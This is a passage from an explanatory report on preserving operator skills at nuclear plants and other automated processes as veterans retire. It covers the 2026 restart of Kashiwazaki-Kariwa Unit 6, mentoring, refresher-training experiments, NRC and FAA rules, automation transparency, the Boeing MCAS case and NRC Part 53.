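The main substitute was the simulator, where TEPCO's operators practise start-ups, shutdowns and accidents, including some worse than Fukushima. The company says it has also held more than 190 station-wide emergency exercises since 2011 and over 33,000 smaller drills, such as connecting a power truck or clearing rubble. The Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, an outside assessor, judged the operator training practical and effective, and the May 2024 reviewers thought other Japanese utilities should measure theirs against it. Both groups know the industry, but one of the reviewers sat on a committee that advises TEPCO's board, and TEPCO's summary gives no test scores.

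TEPCO and Tohoku Electric, which runs Onagawa, also sent inexperienced operators to thermal power stations. These have much of the same equipment, including turbines and large pumps, and TEPCO hopes that time there will give operators a feel for a working plant. TEPCO sent some operators to other companies' reactors too. However, until Onagawa 2 and Shimane 2 restarted in 2024, the only reactors running in Japan were pressurised-water reactors. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has boiling-water reactors, which boil water inside the reactor instead of in separate steam generators. Operators sent to the pressurised-water reactors could learn how a shift works at a running nuclear plant, but they had to learn much about controlling their own reactors elsewhere.

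Utilities have also brought back retired operators as instructors. Veterans say some skills, such as noticing an odd sound or smell on rounds, can be learned only at a running plant. Tohoku Electric likewise told Bloomberg that workers need first-hand knowledge of an operating reactor to detect problems. A manager at Toshiba, which did safety work for the Onagawa restart, said on-site experience differs from inheriting skills face to face. Toshiba has been sending its own recruits to Onagawa to gain that experience.

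All of this evidence is testimony. It is plausible, because a simulator reproduces the control room but not the pump room, where an operator may smell a hot bearing before any instrument shows a fault. The Tennessee Valley Authority steamfitter who judged corroded pipes by tapping them had this kind of skill. But nobody quoted here has measured how many faults operators find by sound or smell, or whether newcomers miss more of them. Veterans also have some reason to overrate the skills that make them hard to replace.

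### The restart of Unit 6

TEPCO planned to start Unit 6 on 20 January 2026, but was delayed by a day while it found out why an alarm had failed to sound during a test. TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所６号機の起動状況* (2026) records what happened next. At 19:02 on 21 January, the crew began withdrawing the control rods, which absorb neutrons to hold back the chain reaction. By 20:28 the reaction was sustaining itself. At 00:28 on 22 January, an alarm for a single rod sounded in the system that moves and monitors the rods. The crew stopped withdrawing rods, and staff replaced an electrical part in the control panel, but the problem remained. TEPCO shut the reactor down later that day to investigate.

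The cause was slight changes in the current in one cable, which were within the safe range, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO changed the alarm setting and restarted the reactor on 9 February. TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所 6号機の起動工程について* (2026) shows that the company connected the generator on 16 February, stopped the plant for a planned inspection from 20 to 23 February and reached full output on 3 March.

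On 14 March the company took the generator off the grid because another alarm indicated a small leak of current to earth. It reconnected the generator on 22 March, according to Niigata Prefecture's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の状況（３月分）* (2026). Commercial operation began on 16 April, about 50 days late. JAIF (2026), the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, listed no further stops in its status report of 7 August.

An alarm set too sensitively would have sounded for any crew, so the January alarm is not evidence of inexperience. A veteran who had started the unit many times might have suspected a harmless cause sooner, but stopping was sensible while nobody knew the cause. The crew at Longford had become used to its alarms, with much worse results. The shutdown is also little evidence of the operators' judgement, since the plant's head, Takeyuki Inagaki, said that the decision was his.

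The restart shows that a group with many first-time operators, supported by veterans, could bring a reactor to full power and keep it there for months. This achievement counts against critics who expected the inexperienced crews to fail at the start-up. It is much weaker evidence that such crews can oversee automated systems. TEPCO's *第275回「地域の会」定例会資料* (2026) describes the last inspection before commercial operation, which involved about 250 measurements, with instrument readings every half hour for four hours. The inspection tested whether the plant was working properly, but it could not test whether the crew would notice a false reading or could take back control from a failed controller.

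Niigata Prefecture also increased its own monitoring of the plant during the start-up and returned to normal monitoring on 16 April, according to its *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の状況（４月分）* (2026). Supervision is probably harder in the quiet months afterwards, when little happens and fewer people are watching.

TEPCO could learn more from its simulator by giving the same unannounced faults to operators who ran reactors before the shutdown and operators who never did. The comparison would be rough, because the groups differ in age and in how recently they trained, but it would be more informative than the number of drills. If the newcomers handled control-room faults as well as the veterans, the remaining concern would be the rounds.

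#### How long the new operators will have a reactor to learn on

Unit 6 may not run long enough to make up for the lost years. Japanese rules require a backup facility to protect the reactor's containment after a terrorist attack, and Unit 6 must shut down if TEPCO has not finished one by September 2029. In January 2026, TEPCO expected to finish it in September 2031, so the new operators would have less than three and a half years of commercial operation before a two-year shutdown.

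Unit 7 might fill the gap, since TEPCO expected to complete its anti-terrorism facility in August 2029. However, 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026) reports that TEPCO is revising the schedule for both units after finding uneven concrete. Veterans who plan to retire around 2030 should therefore do as much of their teaching as possible while Unit 6 is running.

### Overlap in post

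Most employers still have a running process to teach on, but they need to bring the expert and the successor together to use it. The most direct way is to appoint the successor before the expert leaves, so that both hold the post for a time. The successor first watches, then does the work while the expert watches, and finally works alone while the expert is still nearby.

Employing a successor alongside the expert costs a second salary for as long as they overlap, and budgets usually allow one person per post. The overlap can't be very short either, since a new operator can need up to two years of training just to get a licence.

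An overlap also teaches only what happens to come up. If a certain upset strikes at random, the chance that the pair see at least one is:

chance = 1 − e^(−length of overlap ÷ average time between upsets)

If an upset occurs once in five years on average, an expert and a successor who overlap for one year have an 18 percent chance of seeing one together. The chance rises to 33 percent with a two-year overlap and reaches 50 percent after about three and a half years. For a fault that occurs once in twenty years, a two-year overlap gives a chance of about 10 percent. Overlap therefore works well for teaching routine operation and how a particular valve behaves, but poorly for teaching rare faults. The expert has to describe those, or an instructor has to build them into a simulator.

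Automation makes it less likely that a successor will see an expert handle a disturbance. If a digital controller deals with most disturbances in a steam generator, the two can work side by side for two years and see only a steady water level. The expert would have to create the lesson, by asking the successor what the valve should be doing or by having them practise on a simulator with the controller switched off.

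The Tennessee Valley Authority requires managers to plan such overlaps for its high-priority posts. It is unclear how many employers pay for them or what effect they have. Measuring the benefit would require comparing how similar successors with and without an overlap handle the same faults.

### Mentoring

In mentoring, an experienced colleague takes responsibility for a newcomer's learning while both do their own jobs, so it doesn't require a second person in the same post. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, veterans go with younger operators to training and to work on the plant, advise them on each operation, explain what could happen if they got it wrong, and teach them what to look at on rounds. Since August 2023 the station has also paired workers with managers for observation, to improve the skills of auxiliary operators. Onagawa assigned experienced operators to support its inexperienced staff.

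Mentoring takes up the mentor's time, which is easy to underestimate because it never appears as a separate item in a budget. Four hours a week comes to about 200 hours a year. The plants that most need mentoring have the fewest people to do it, particularly where mid-career staff are scarce.

Mentoring is common, and researchers have studied it more than the other methods here, though seldom for this purpose. A 2008 meta-analysis by the psychologist Lillian Eby and colleagues found that people with mentors did better on a wide range of outcomes, such as attitudes to work and career success, but that the differences were generally small. Some of the difference may arise because mentors tend to pick promising people. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether mentored operators diagnose faults better, and the Japanese utilities offer only their own descriptions of what they do as evidence on that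 question.

How the mentor teaches probably matters as much as the number of hours. A veteran who glances at the panel and names the fault leaves the newcomer with nothing to work out. The mathematics students whose AI tutor gave hints did better than those whose tutor gave answers, at least in practice sessions. A human mentor could follow the same rule by waiting to speak until the newcomer has said what is wrong and why.

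### Phased retirement

In phased retirement, an expert who would otherwise leave works part-time for a year or two. The US federal government has offered a version since 2014. The employee works half-time for half pay and draws about half of their pension. They must normally spend at least a fifth of their working hours mentoring, which is four hours in a 20-hour week.

Phased retirement can add or reduce teaching time, depending on what the expert would have done otherwise. Two years of half-time work add one working year if the expert would have retired at once, but lose one if they would have stayed on full-time. An employer can't easily tell which experts would have retired, since both groups will say they are interested. The scheme is also most attractive to people who like their work and might have stayed.

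GAO found in a 2017 audit that formal phased retirement programmes were uncommon among American employers. Shift work may be an extra obstacle in control rooms, which need a full crew at every hour, although a half-time veteran could work in training instead. The evidence for phased retirement is mostly testimony from employers and staff who like the flexibility, and none of it shows that successors become better at handling faults.

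### Rehired retirees

An employer that failed to plan can still ask the expert to come back. This is routine in Japan, where the law requires employers with a retirement age below 65 to keep employing staff who want to work until that age. Most employers rehire them, usually for less pay. Elsewhere, a retiree may return as a contractor and charge more than before.

One clear advantage of rehiring over the other methods is that the employer can wait to see what the successors don't know. The Finnish accounting firm, for example, discovered the gaps in its knowledge only after its key user had left. A plant that finds its new operators overfilling a vessel in the simulator could bring back someone who used to control the level by hand.

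It is also the least certain to be available, because the retiree may be ill, working elsewhere or unwilling. Their knowledge goes out of date, too. An operator who retired from Unit 6 in 2016 had not run it since 2012 and may never have used equipment that TEPCO has installed since. This is a bigger problem for teaching the control panel than for teaching how the process behaves.

No study cited here compares plants that rehired retirees with plants that did not. The effect of rehiring probably depends on the job retirees return to. A retired operator who fills an empty place on a shift keeps the plant staffed, but takes a place in which a successor could have learned. In the simulator, the same person can teach several successors at once, and the plant doesn't have to spare anyone from its shifts.

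## Refresher training and required practice

A successor who has learned to hold a steam generator's water level by hand can lose the skill if a controller does the job for the next five years. *Refresher training* aims to restore a skill to its level at the end of initial training, so it does little for operators who never learned to run the process by hand.

Most of the research on refreshers concerns automation and disuse. It rarely deals with retirement.

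### The skills that operators use least

Operators at an automated plant seldom start it up, move a feedwater valve by hand or diagnose a faulty controller, yet these are the skills they need most when the automation fails.

Even planned work can be rare. If a reactor starts up once every 18 months, after refuelling, and five crews take turns, each crew would lead a start-up about once every seven and a half years. Unplanned shutdowns would give the crews more practice, but plants try to avoid them.

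Supervisors can share out rare jobs so that the same few people don't always do them. A chemical plant operator, quoted in the review *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), described planning the staff "so that everyone does everything regularly", but added that knowledge is still lost when someone is away from the work for a long time. Sharing also gives each person less practice, so if a plant has only one start-up every 18 months, its crews need to practise them somewhere else.

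### Experiments on a simulated plant

Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher training in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*. They taught 240 engineering students, 80 in each of three studies, to start up a computer-simulated waste-water plant. The students had to open valves in the right order, wait for tanks to fill, switch on a heater, wait for it to reach 60°C and then start the column that separates purified gas from the water. They had three or four minutes to complete the basic 13-step procedure and were also supposed to check the level in another tank every 50 seconds.

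The three studies used different versions of the task:

- In the fixed version, the students always carried out the same 13 steps.
- In the branching version, they then had to read a temperature and choose between two further sets of steps.
- In the parallel version, they had to watch a second tank during the start-up and adjust other equipment when its level rose or fell too far.

The students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, three groups had a half-hour refresher and a fourth had none. The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. The test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The mental-rehearsal group did not run the plant, but put the steps in order, labelled valves on a picture and looked for errors in a written procedure. In the third week everyone started the plant again without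 help, and the researchers scored the first attempt.

| Version of the task | Practice | Test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Branching | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Parallel | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

The percentages are the share of possible mistakes that the average student made in the third week. At the end of the first week, the group averages had ranged from 11 to 27 percent. Across all three studies, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than a test. A test and mental rehearsal did not differ significantly.

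In the fixed version of the task, practice and a test worked about equally well, and any difference between them could be due to chance. In the parallel version, the practice group produced an average of 294 litres of purified gas, compared with 159 for the test group. Frank and Kluge suggest that people can learn to divide their attention only by practising it.

The branching version is the most relevant to diagnosis because the students had to interpret a reading before they acted, though they already knew both possible responses. In this version, refresher training overall did not produce significantly better results than no refresher. The mental-rehearsal group produced less than one litre on average, compared with 160 for the test group and 106 for the practice group. The difference between the test and practice groups could easily be due to chance. The rehearsal result is a concern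 for plants that replace simulator sessions with an online course, since the course may consist of much the same exercises.

Students without a refresher lost a lot of skill in two weeks. In the branching version, their average output fell from 396 litres to 19. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which compared each student's best attempt in the first week with their first attempt in the third. The plant also produces no purified gas until the last steps are complete, so one early mistake can reduce the output to zero.

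The advantage of practice may also come partly from repetition, because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once. Frank and Kluge nevertheless think a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. A test might be quicker in a workplace, but in their experiment both kinds of session lasted about half an hour.

Two earlier experiments on the same simulated plant, published in 2014 with 68 people in each, distinguished between keeping a skill and remembering a procedure. In the first, people either practised the start-up or had to demonstrate it. Both groups kept their skill, although demonstrating the start-up took more mental effort. In the second, people either rehearsed the procedure mentally or took a knowledge test on it. They remembered the procedure, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. So an operator who can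 recite the steps for taking over a feedwater valve may still carry them out badly.

#### Stress and the second task

Managers who want production back quickly often watch operators restart a plant after a failure. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) imitated this pressure with 76 engineering students who performed the fixed version of the start-up. Before the final attempt, half of the students gave a talk and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of a camera and two unfriendly assessors in white coats. The others did similar exercises without an audience.

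Stress did not reduce the amount of gas the students produced, but it made them worse at checking the other tank. Students who had taken a refresher did better with or without stress. The effect of stress suggests that a crew under pressure might carry out a restart correctly and still miss a fault elsewhere in the plant. An instructor who scores only the restart would not notice the missed fault.

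Frank and Kluge's students were poor at the same checks. In the third week, every group in all three studies missed more than half of them. Some groups had already missed that many in the first week, so forgetting was not the only reason. The students may have treated the checks as less important than the start-up, much as a busy crew might.

### From students to control-room crews

The amount the students forgot is very weak evidence of how much a licensed operator would forget. The students had trained for two hours, worked alone and at the end had to remember every step, whereas an operator has trained for a year or two, works in a crew and has a written procedure to follow.

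The ranking of the refreshers is more likely to carry over, at least for the parts of a job that an operator cannot do just by following a written procedure. A procedure can supply a forgotten step, but the operator still has to watch several readings while moving a valve, and practice helped the students most with this kind of task. Experience offers some protection against skill decay, but Frank and Kluge cite evidence that experienced operators still lose skills and that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. This is consistent with research on airline pilots.

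The experiments are weaker evidence about rare faults. The final test used the same start-up that participants had learned at the beginning, whereas a crew may have to adapt what it practised to a fault it has never seen. The test also came about a week after the refresher, so the experiments cannot show whether one session a year is enough.

The 2022 review covers longer gaps. Marina Klostermann and three colleagues examined 58 publications on the decay of complex skills, about three-fifths of them experiments. The time without practice ranged from less than a week to three years and averaged 17 weeks. They concluded that even minor refreshers reduce decay, and that the task, the type of training and the person's ability, experience and motivation all matter. This supports short, frequent sessions, but the review does not combine the results into one estimate of how well refreshers work.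 Many nuclear exercises take place only every one or two years, a much longer gap than the average in the experiments.

According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022), less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises than from going over the material mentally. A plant that is replacing veterans with recent recruits may therefore need to schedule more simulator time for its new crews than it did for the old ones.

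#### Two trials in the chemical industry

In *What should I do now*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) say the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to aviation's. They tested short refreshers with people from the industry in two studies. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality. They made fewer errors, responded faster and handled the emergencies better. In the other, 45 people took part in three game-like sessions at work to refresh the skills a crew needs to share information and coordinate. Afterwards, they used these skills more and were more aware of them.

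These results are encouraging for plants that cannot afford a full-scope simulator. But the trainees were still learning the trade, so some of their improvement may have been ordinary learning rather than recovery of a lost skill. The crew study compared people before and after the sessions, and people often behave differently once they know what an assessor is looking for. Neither study shows how an experienced crew would cope with a real failure years later.

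#### Deciding what to practise

A refresher prepares people only for situations an instructor has thought to include. The 2022 review describes a chemical plant where operators had prepared for Hurricane Harvey in 2017 but did not recognise how dangerous the flooding could become, because none of the experienced staff remembered how severe earlier floods had been. The plant lost its cooling, and chemicals decomposed and caught fire. Practising the existing hurricane plan more might not have helped.

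Experienced staff can supply some of the missing cases before they retire by describing the upsets that surprised them most. The plant then has to keep repeating the resulting exercises after those staff have left, when few people will remember why the exercises were scheduled.

### What the rules require

#### Reactor operators

According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the rules in force on 6 August 2026 require reactor operators to work a minimum time on shift and take regular tests. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant and the required shift handovers, before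 returning to normal duties.

Operators must also complete a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years and then starts again. It includes a comprehensive written exam, and every year they must pass an operating test by showing that they understand and can perform a broad sample of the actions their job may require.

The rules also list 27 operations and faults to practise. Those that operators must practise every year include:

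- starting up and shutting down the plant
- controlling the steam generators or feedwater by hand during start-up and shutdown
- losing reactor coolant, electrical power or all feedwater

Operators practise other items every two years, such as responding to a stuck control rod or to a fault in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do any of these on a simulator that behaves like their plant and has a similar control layout. The commission may also approve a different programme if the plant has based it on a systematic analysis of the job.

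This is a far stronger safeguard than the accounting firm in Finland had, and it covers some of the skills that automation takes away. But the rules leave a lot to the instructor, including how a fault begins. A feedwater fault can begin with a loud alarm, or with a level sensor that drifts for an hour without setting off an alarm. Both would count as practice for a feedwater failure, but only the drifting sensor tests whether the crew can supervise the controller.

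Senior operators can also get credit for directing an exercise while someone else operates the controls. This makes sense for people whose job is to direct, but a senior operator could meet the requirement for years without operating the controls themselves. The 40 supervised hours have a similar weakness in a plant that has lost its experienced operators, because the supervising colleague must have a licence but may never have controlled the real steam generators by hand.

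The rules may soon change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from February, lists the rules for operators' licences among those the commission is revising. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. More flexible licensing need not mean less practice. If the commission does reduce requirements, cutting the minimum number of shifts would probably do less harm than cutting the annual test.

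#### Airline pilots

To fly a given type of aircraft, American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days. A pilot who does not meet this requirement has to requalify under supervision. Pilots also take regular proficiency checks.

Pilots can meet the landing rule with very little flying by hand, because on a long flight they may switch on the autopilot soon after take-off and switch it off shortly before landing. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often in suitable conditions, for example when the workload was low. Airlines did not have to follow this advice.

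Three years later, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation audited the FAA's oversight of cockpit automation and found that the agency could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had changed anything. The auditors also found that the agency had no adequate process for assessing how well pilots monitored the automation or flew without it, and even complete records of how often they flew by hand would not have provided that assessment.

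### Counting hours and measuring ability

Suppose two reactor operators each work 60 hours in a quarter. One is on shift during a start-up and spends much of it controlling feedwater by hand. The other sits through five quiet shifts at full power. The plant's records show that both have met the requirement, but only the first has practised manual control.

A count shows how much opportunity a person had to stay in practice. It is easy to collect, hard to dispute and useful for identifying someone who has been away from the control room for months. Recording what the person did, such as how many minutes they controlled the valve by hand, would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show how well they did it.

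To measure ability, somebody has to set a task and score the result. In an exercise with a drifting level sensor, an instructor could record how long the operator took to notice the drift, whether they found the faulty sensor, and how far the water level strayed after they switched to manual control. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that a practice requirement misses. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had presumably met the landing rule, yet nearly all of them followed a false airspeed reading until the aircraft was close to stalling.

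The nuclear operating test comes much closer to measuring ability than the landing rule does. Its main weaknesses are that operators know when it will happen and that a pass can hide a decline. If the pass mark is 80 and an operator's score falls from 96 to 83 over four years, the operator passes every time. A plant that records only passes would miss the decline, so it should keep the scores and compare them over time for each skill, especially for work the automation normally does. Plants usually run these tests themselves and certify the results to the commission, which can also run its own. A plant that is short of licensed operators therefore has an incentive to test leniently.

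Test requirements and shift requirements are both useful, because a test can sample only a few faults and regular work keeps people familiar with the rest of the plant. But if a regulator could impose only one, a demanding test would be better evidence that people can oversee the plant than more shifts would be.

### Practising on a live process

Operators who practice on the real plant experience its sounds and smells, and they also see how it actually responds to a valve. A simulator's response can be wrong if its model is inaccurate. For example, if the model makes the water level settle too quickly, operators may learn to move the valve too soon.

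Mistakes on a live process, however, can be expensive or dangerous. An operator who overcorrects the water level in a steam generator can trip the reactor. If a 1,000-megawatt unit then stays off for a day and electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the plant loses nearly $1 million in sales. The shutdown also puts the equipment through rapid changes in temperature and pressure. In a chemical plant, a mistake might release something toxic.

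Start-ups provide the most practice in manual control, but they are among the more dangerous times to learn. After Hurricane Harvey, the US Chemical Safety Board warned oil and chemical companies to take special care when restarting. According to Kluge and colleagues, the board noted that many activities happen at once during a restart and that operators run many automatic systems by hand. A crew should therefore rehearse in a simulator first, then use the real start-up to confirm what it has learned.

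American rules let reactor operators rehearse a serious emergency at the plant's real control panel by discussing what they would do, without moving the controls. This teaches them where things are, but it resembles the mental rehearsal that helped the students least when they had to choose between two responses. If the plant has a simulator, it is better for rehearsing emergencies.

While a crew trains in the simulator, the plant needs enough other licensed operators to cover its shifts. When money is tight, managers may be tempted to cut exercises for faults that have not happened in twenty years, although normal work gives operators the least practice in handling those faults.

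Some live practice can be fairly safe. An airline can let pilots fly by hand in good weather and light traffic, with a colleague watching and the autopilot available. A power plant could have an operator control one valve by hand for half an hour during a planned reduction in power, within limits approved for that plant. If the level it controls moved outside those limits, a colleague would switch the controller back on. The exercise would give the operator a feel for the real valve, but it would not show how the operator copes when the controller has failed, because a working controller would be on standby.

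## Designing automation that its overseers can follow or need not rescue

Practice helps operators rescue a process when its automation fails. Designers can make this easier by showing operators what the automation is doing, or they can build a process that reaches a safe state without their help. Both approaches are attractive when experienced operators are leaving, because they demand less of the successors. The evidence for both comes from automation researchers, who seldom consider retirement.

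### Showing what the automation is doing

A simple display for a steam generator shows the water level. A fuller one might also show that the controller's target level is 50 percent, that it uses level sensor A, and that it has been opening the feedwater valve for six hours. *Automation transparency* is the principle that operators should be able to see what the automation is responsible for, what its goal is, what it is doing and what it cannot do.

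Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the idea in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed what the automation of individual pieces of equipment was doing, including controllers, protective devices and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock might stop a pump from starting while its supply valve is shut. Crews performed better with these displays. In the third experiment, the automation carried out the plant's procedures itself, and separate displays of its activity did not improve crews' performance.

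One likely reason is that a local controller does a single job, so an operator who sees the valve move can find the explanation next to it. Automation that carries out a procedure operates many pieces of equipment in turn, and the operator has to follow it on one screen while watching the plant on others. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe write in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) that a 2009 experiment, evidently this third one, showed that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. But slides by Skraaning and Jamieson show that the experiment also varied the staffing of several reactor units, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, so it is hard to be sure why the transparency displays failed to help.

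Research outside the nuclear industry is inconclusive. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the most ambitious design method, which a US military laboratory developed for people working with robots and software agents. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the displays showed more information. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and the few studies that measured situation awareness found small effects or none. Designers also interpreted the method differently, so the studies did not all test the same thing.

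The nuclear experiments used licensed crews, so they do not show whether transparency can make up for inexperience. A newcomer who reads that a valve is 76 percent open may not know that this is unusual. A more helpful display would also show that the valve is normally 60 percent open at this power, that it is opening by 2 percentage points an hour, and that at this rate it will be fully open in 12 hours. Veterans could help choose the comparisons before they leave, and the plant's past readings could supply the numbers. The display should also show the reading from a second level sensor, because if the first is faulty, the display may clearly explain a water level that is wrong.

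### Automation that Boeing hid from pilots

Designers sometimes hide automation deliberately. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing wanted the new aircraft to handle like the old one so that pilots would need little retraining.

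According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing wrongly assumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need human intervention. The company left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots tried to counter the system but could not see or understand what it was doing, and 346 people died.

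Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS failures, but later combined it with the warning for another system. According to the minutes of a company meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Skraaning and colleagues warn nuclear regulators that designers may find hidden automation attractive for similar reasons.

Designers can reasonably hide what automation does if it is reliable enough and its failure leaves people with a situation they can handle. Electronic stability control, for example, silently corrects a car's skids and saves thousands of lives a year, and few drivers would benefit from reading about each correction. MCAS, the automated flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, met neither condition.

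### When a process can do without rescue

An automatic shutdown can replace human rescue if stopping is safe, cheap and quick. In the steam-generator example, the separate protection system shuts the plant down automatically. An operator who restores the water level by hand avoids a shutdown, but public safety does not depend on that operator.

A reactor can be shut down quickly, but its fuel keeps producing heat. That heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output immediately after shutdown and about half a percent a day later. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, which still requires a substantial cooling system. In a 15-megawatt microreactor, it is 75 kilowatts, and the vessel may be able to lose that much through its walls to the surrounding air.

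*Passive cooling* uses natural effects, such as gravity or the tendency of hot fluid to rise, instead of pumps. It can remove the need for prompt human action, but only if the path for the heat stays open. Fukushima's isolation condenser needed no pump, but its valves closed when the power failed, and the crew misjudged its state.

Stopping also usually means the plant loses sales, and its customers may lose their supply. Managers therefore have a reason to loosen the limits if false alarms keep shutting the plant down.

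An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so if its autopilot disconnects, someone has to fly it to a runway. Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency, but they still have to fly safely until they reach the runway.

A power grid is harder still, because supply has to match demand from second to second. When a line disconnects to prevent damage, its current shifts to other lines and may overload them. A series of shutdowns can therefore black out a region even if each one was right for its own equipment. When a reactor shuts down automatically, the grid's operators have to replace its electricity, so automation at the plant can add to the work of people elsewhere.

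#### An independent second check

A second sensor or computer can also catch a fault before a person has to. Suppose each of two protective devices fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in a million times:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But if 5 percent of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared software error or a flood, both will fail about once in 20,000 times, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent. The second device should therefore differ from the first.

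Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have been safe to hide from pilots if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. A mismatch could then have switched it off, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that handled slightly differently. But if a process depends on automation to remain stable, switching the automation off would only leave the operator to stabilize the process.

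### US licensing rules for reactors that need no rescue

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 rules treat some new reactors as not needing human rescue. The rules took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older licensing routes remain available.

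The text in force on 20 July 2026, published in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), calls such a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". To qualify, its owner has to show that:

- the plant meets its safety limits without relying on people to bring an accident under control
- the risk assessment reaches the same result for the events it analyses
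- no function needed for safety depends on human action
- credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures would not credibly require anyone to operate them by hand
- the plant does not need important human actions even as an extra layer of defence

If the commission agrees, the plant can use *generally licensed reactor operators*. A general licence covers anyone the company employs in that position who follows the rules, so these operators do not apply to the commission for individual licences. The company has to train and test them.

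| Requirement under Part 53 | Plants that rely on operators for safety | Self-reliant plants |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, renewed every six years | General, while the person holds the job |
| First exam | Commission approves each exam in advance | Commission approves the exam programme and may observe |
| Repeat exam | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the approved programme |
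| Staffing | Enough operators to maintain safety functions | Enough to monitor the reactors continually, with someone always responsible |

Training for generally licensed operators must include handling the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. Operators must be able to understand the plant's readings, evaluate an emergency, start a shutdown, direct other staff and notify the authorities. The rules greatly reduce the need to take back manual control, but operators still have to supervise the plant and do some diagnosis.

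Part 53 also requires every plant's displays to show trends and warn when a reading approaches its limit. They must show the actual position of any relief valve that matters for safety, information that would have helped the crew at Three Mile Island. An engineer or physical scientist familiar with the plant must also be available to the shift for situations that the procedures and training do not cover.

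#### The case for lower requirements

If a plant can cool itself without emergency pumps, its operators don't need to learn to start them. Matching their training to the work that remains leaves more time for useful practice. It could also let companies staff new reactors sooner, while licensing operators is a bottleneck. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the general licence for operators as a way to reduce site-specific licensing where safety does not rely on people.

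The commission makes a similar argument about staffing. Its older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift, while Part 53 lets a company propose a number based on the design and workload. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) argued that this produces staffing suited to each plant. It rejected some requests for lighter rules, including one to stop keeping operators' exam answers, which it may need to audit.

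#### Objections

A plant can qualify based only on the events its designers and the commission thought to analyse. If they miss one, the operators may face it without the training that would have helped. Boeing wrongly assumed with MCAS that no such situation would arise. Regulators can demand strong evidence, but their mistakes have worse consequences under a general licence.

Operators at these plants may also get very little practice. One commenter objected that a microreactor might run on one load of fuel for longer than the six-year term of an individual licence. An operator could therefore go more than six years without seeing a restart after refuelling. The older rules require applicants to carry out at least five control movements that affect the nuclear reaction, but Part 53 sets no minimum number. A company's programme could still require more than five, and the commission has to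 approve that programme.

The safety rules also do not guarantee that the plant will keep producing electricity. A self-reliant reactor might shut down safely whenever a sensor drifts, then stay off for weeks because nobody can find the fault. The owner would still need people who can diagnose the problem.

Lower requirements for manual control are reasonable when the evidence for the design is strong. The case for relaxing the requirements for diagnosis is much weaker, since operators still have to evaluate emergencies. Part 53 is too new to have an operating record that could settle the question.

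The rules may change again, since the commission proposed *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) in May 2026. In October it finalised a separate rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors, as gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*. Such data could be better evidence than calculations alone that a reactor can cool itself.

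### Asking experts before they leave

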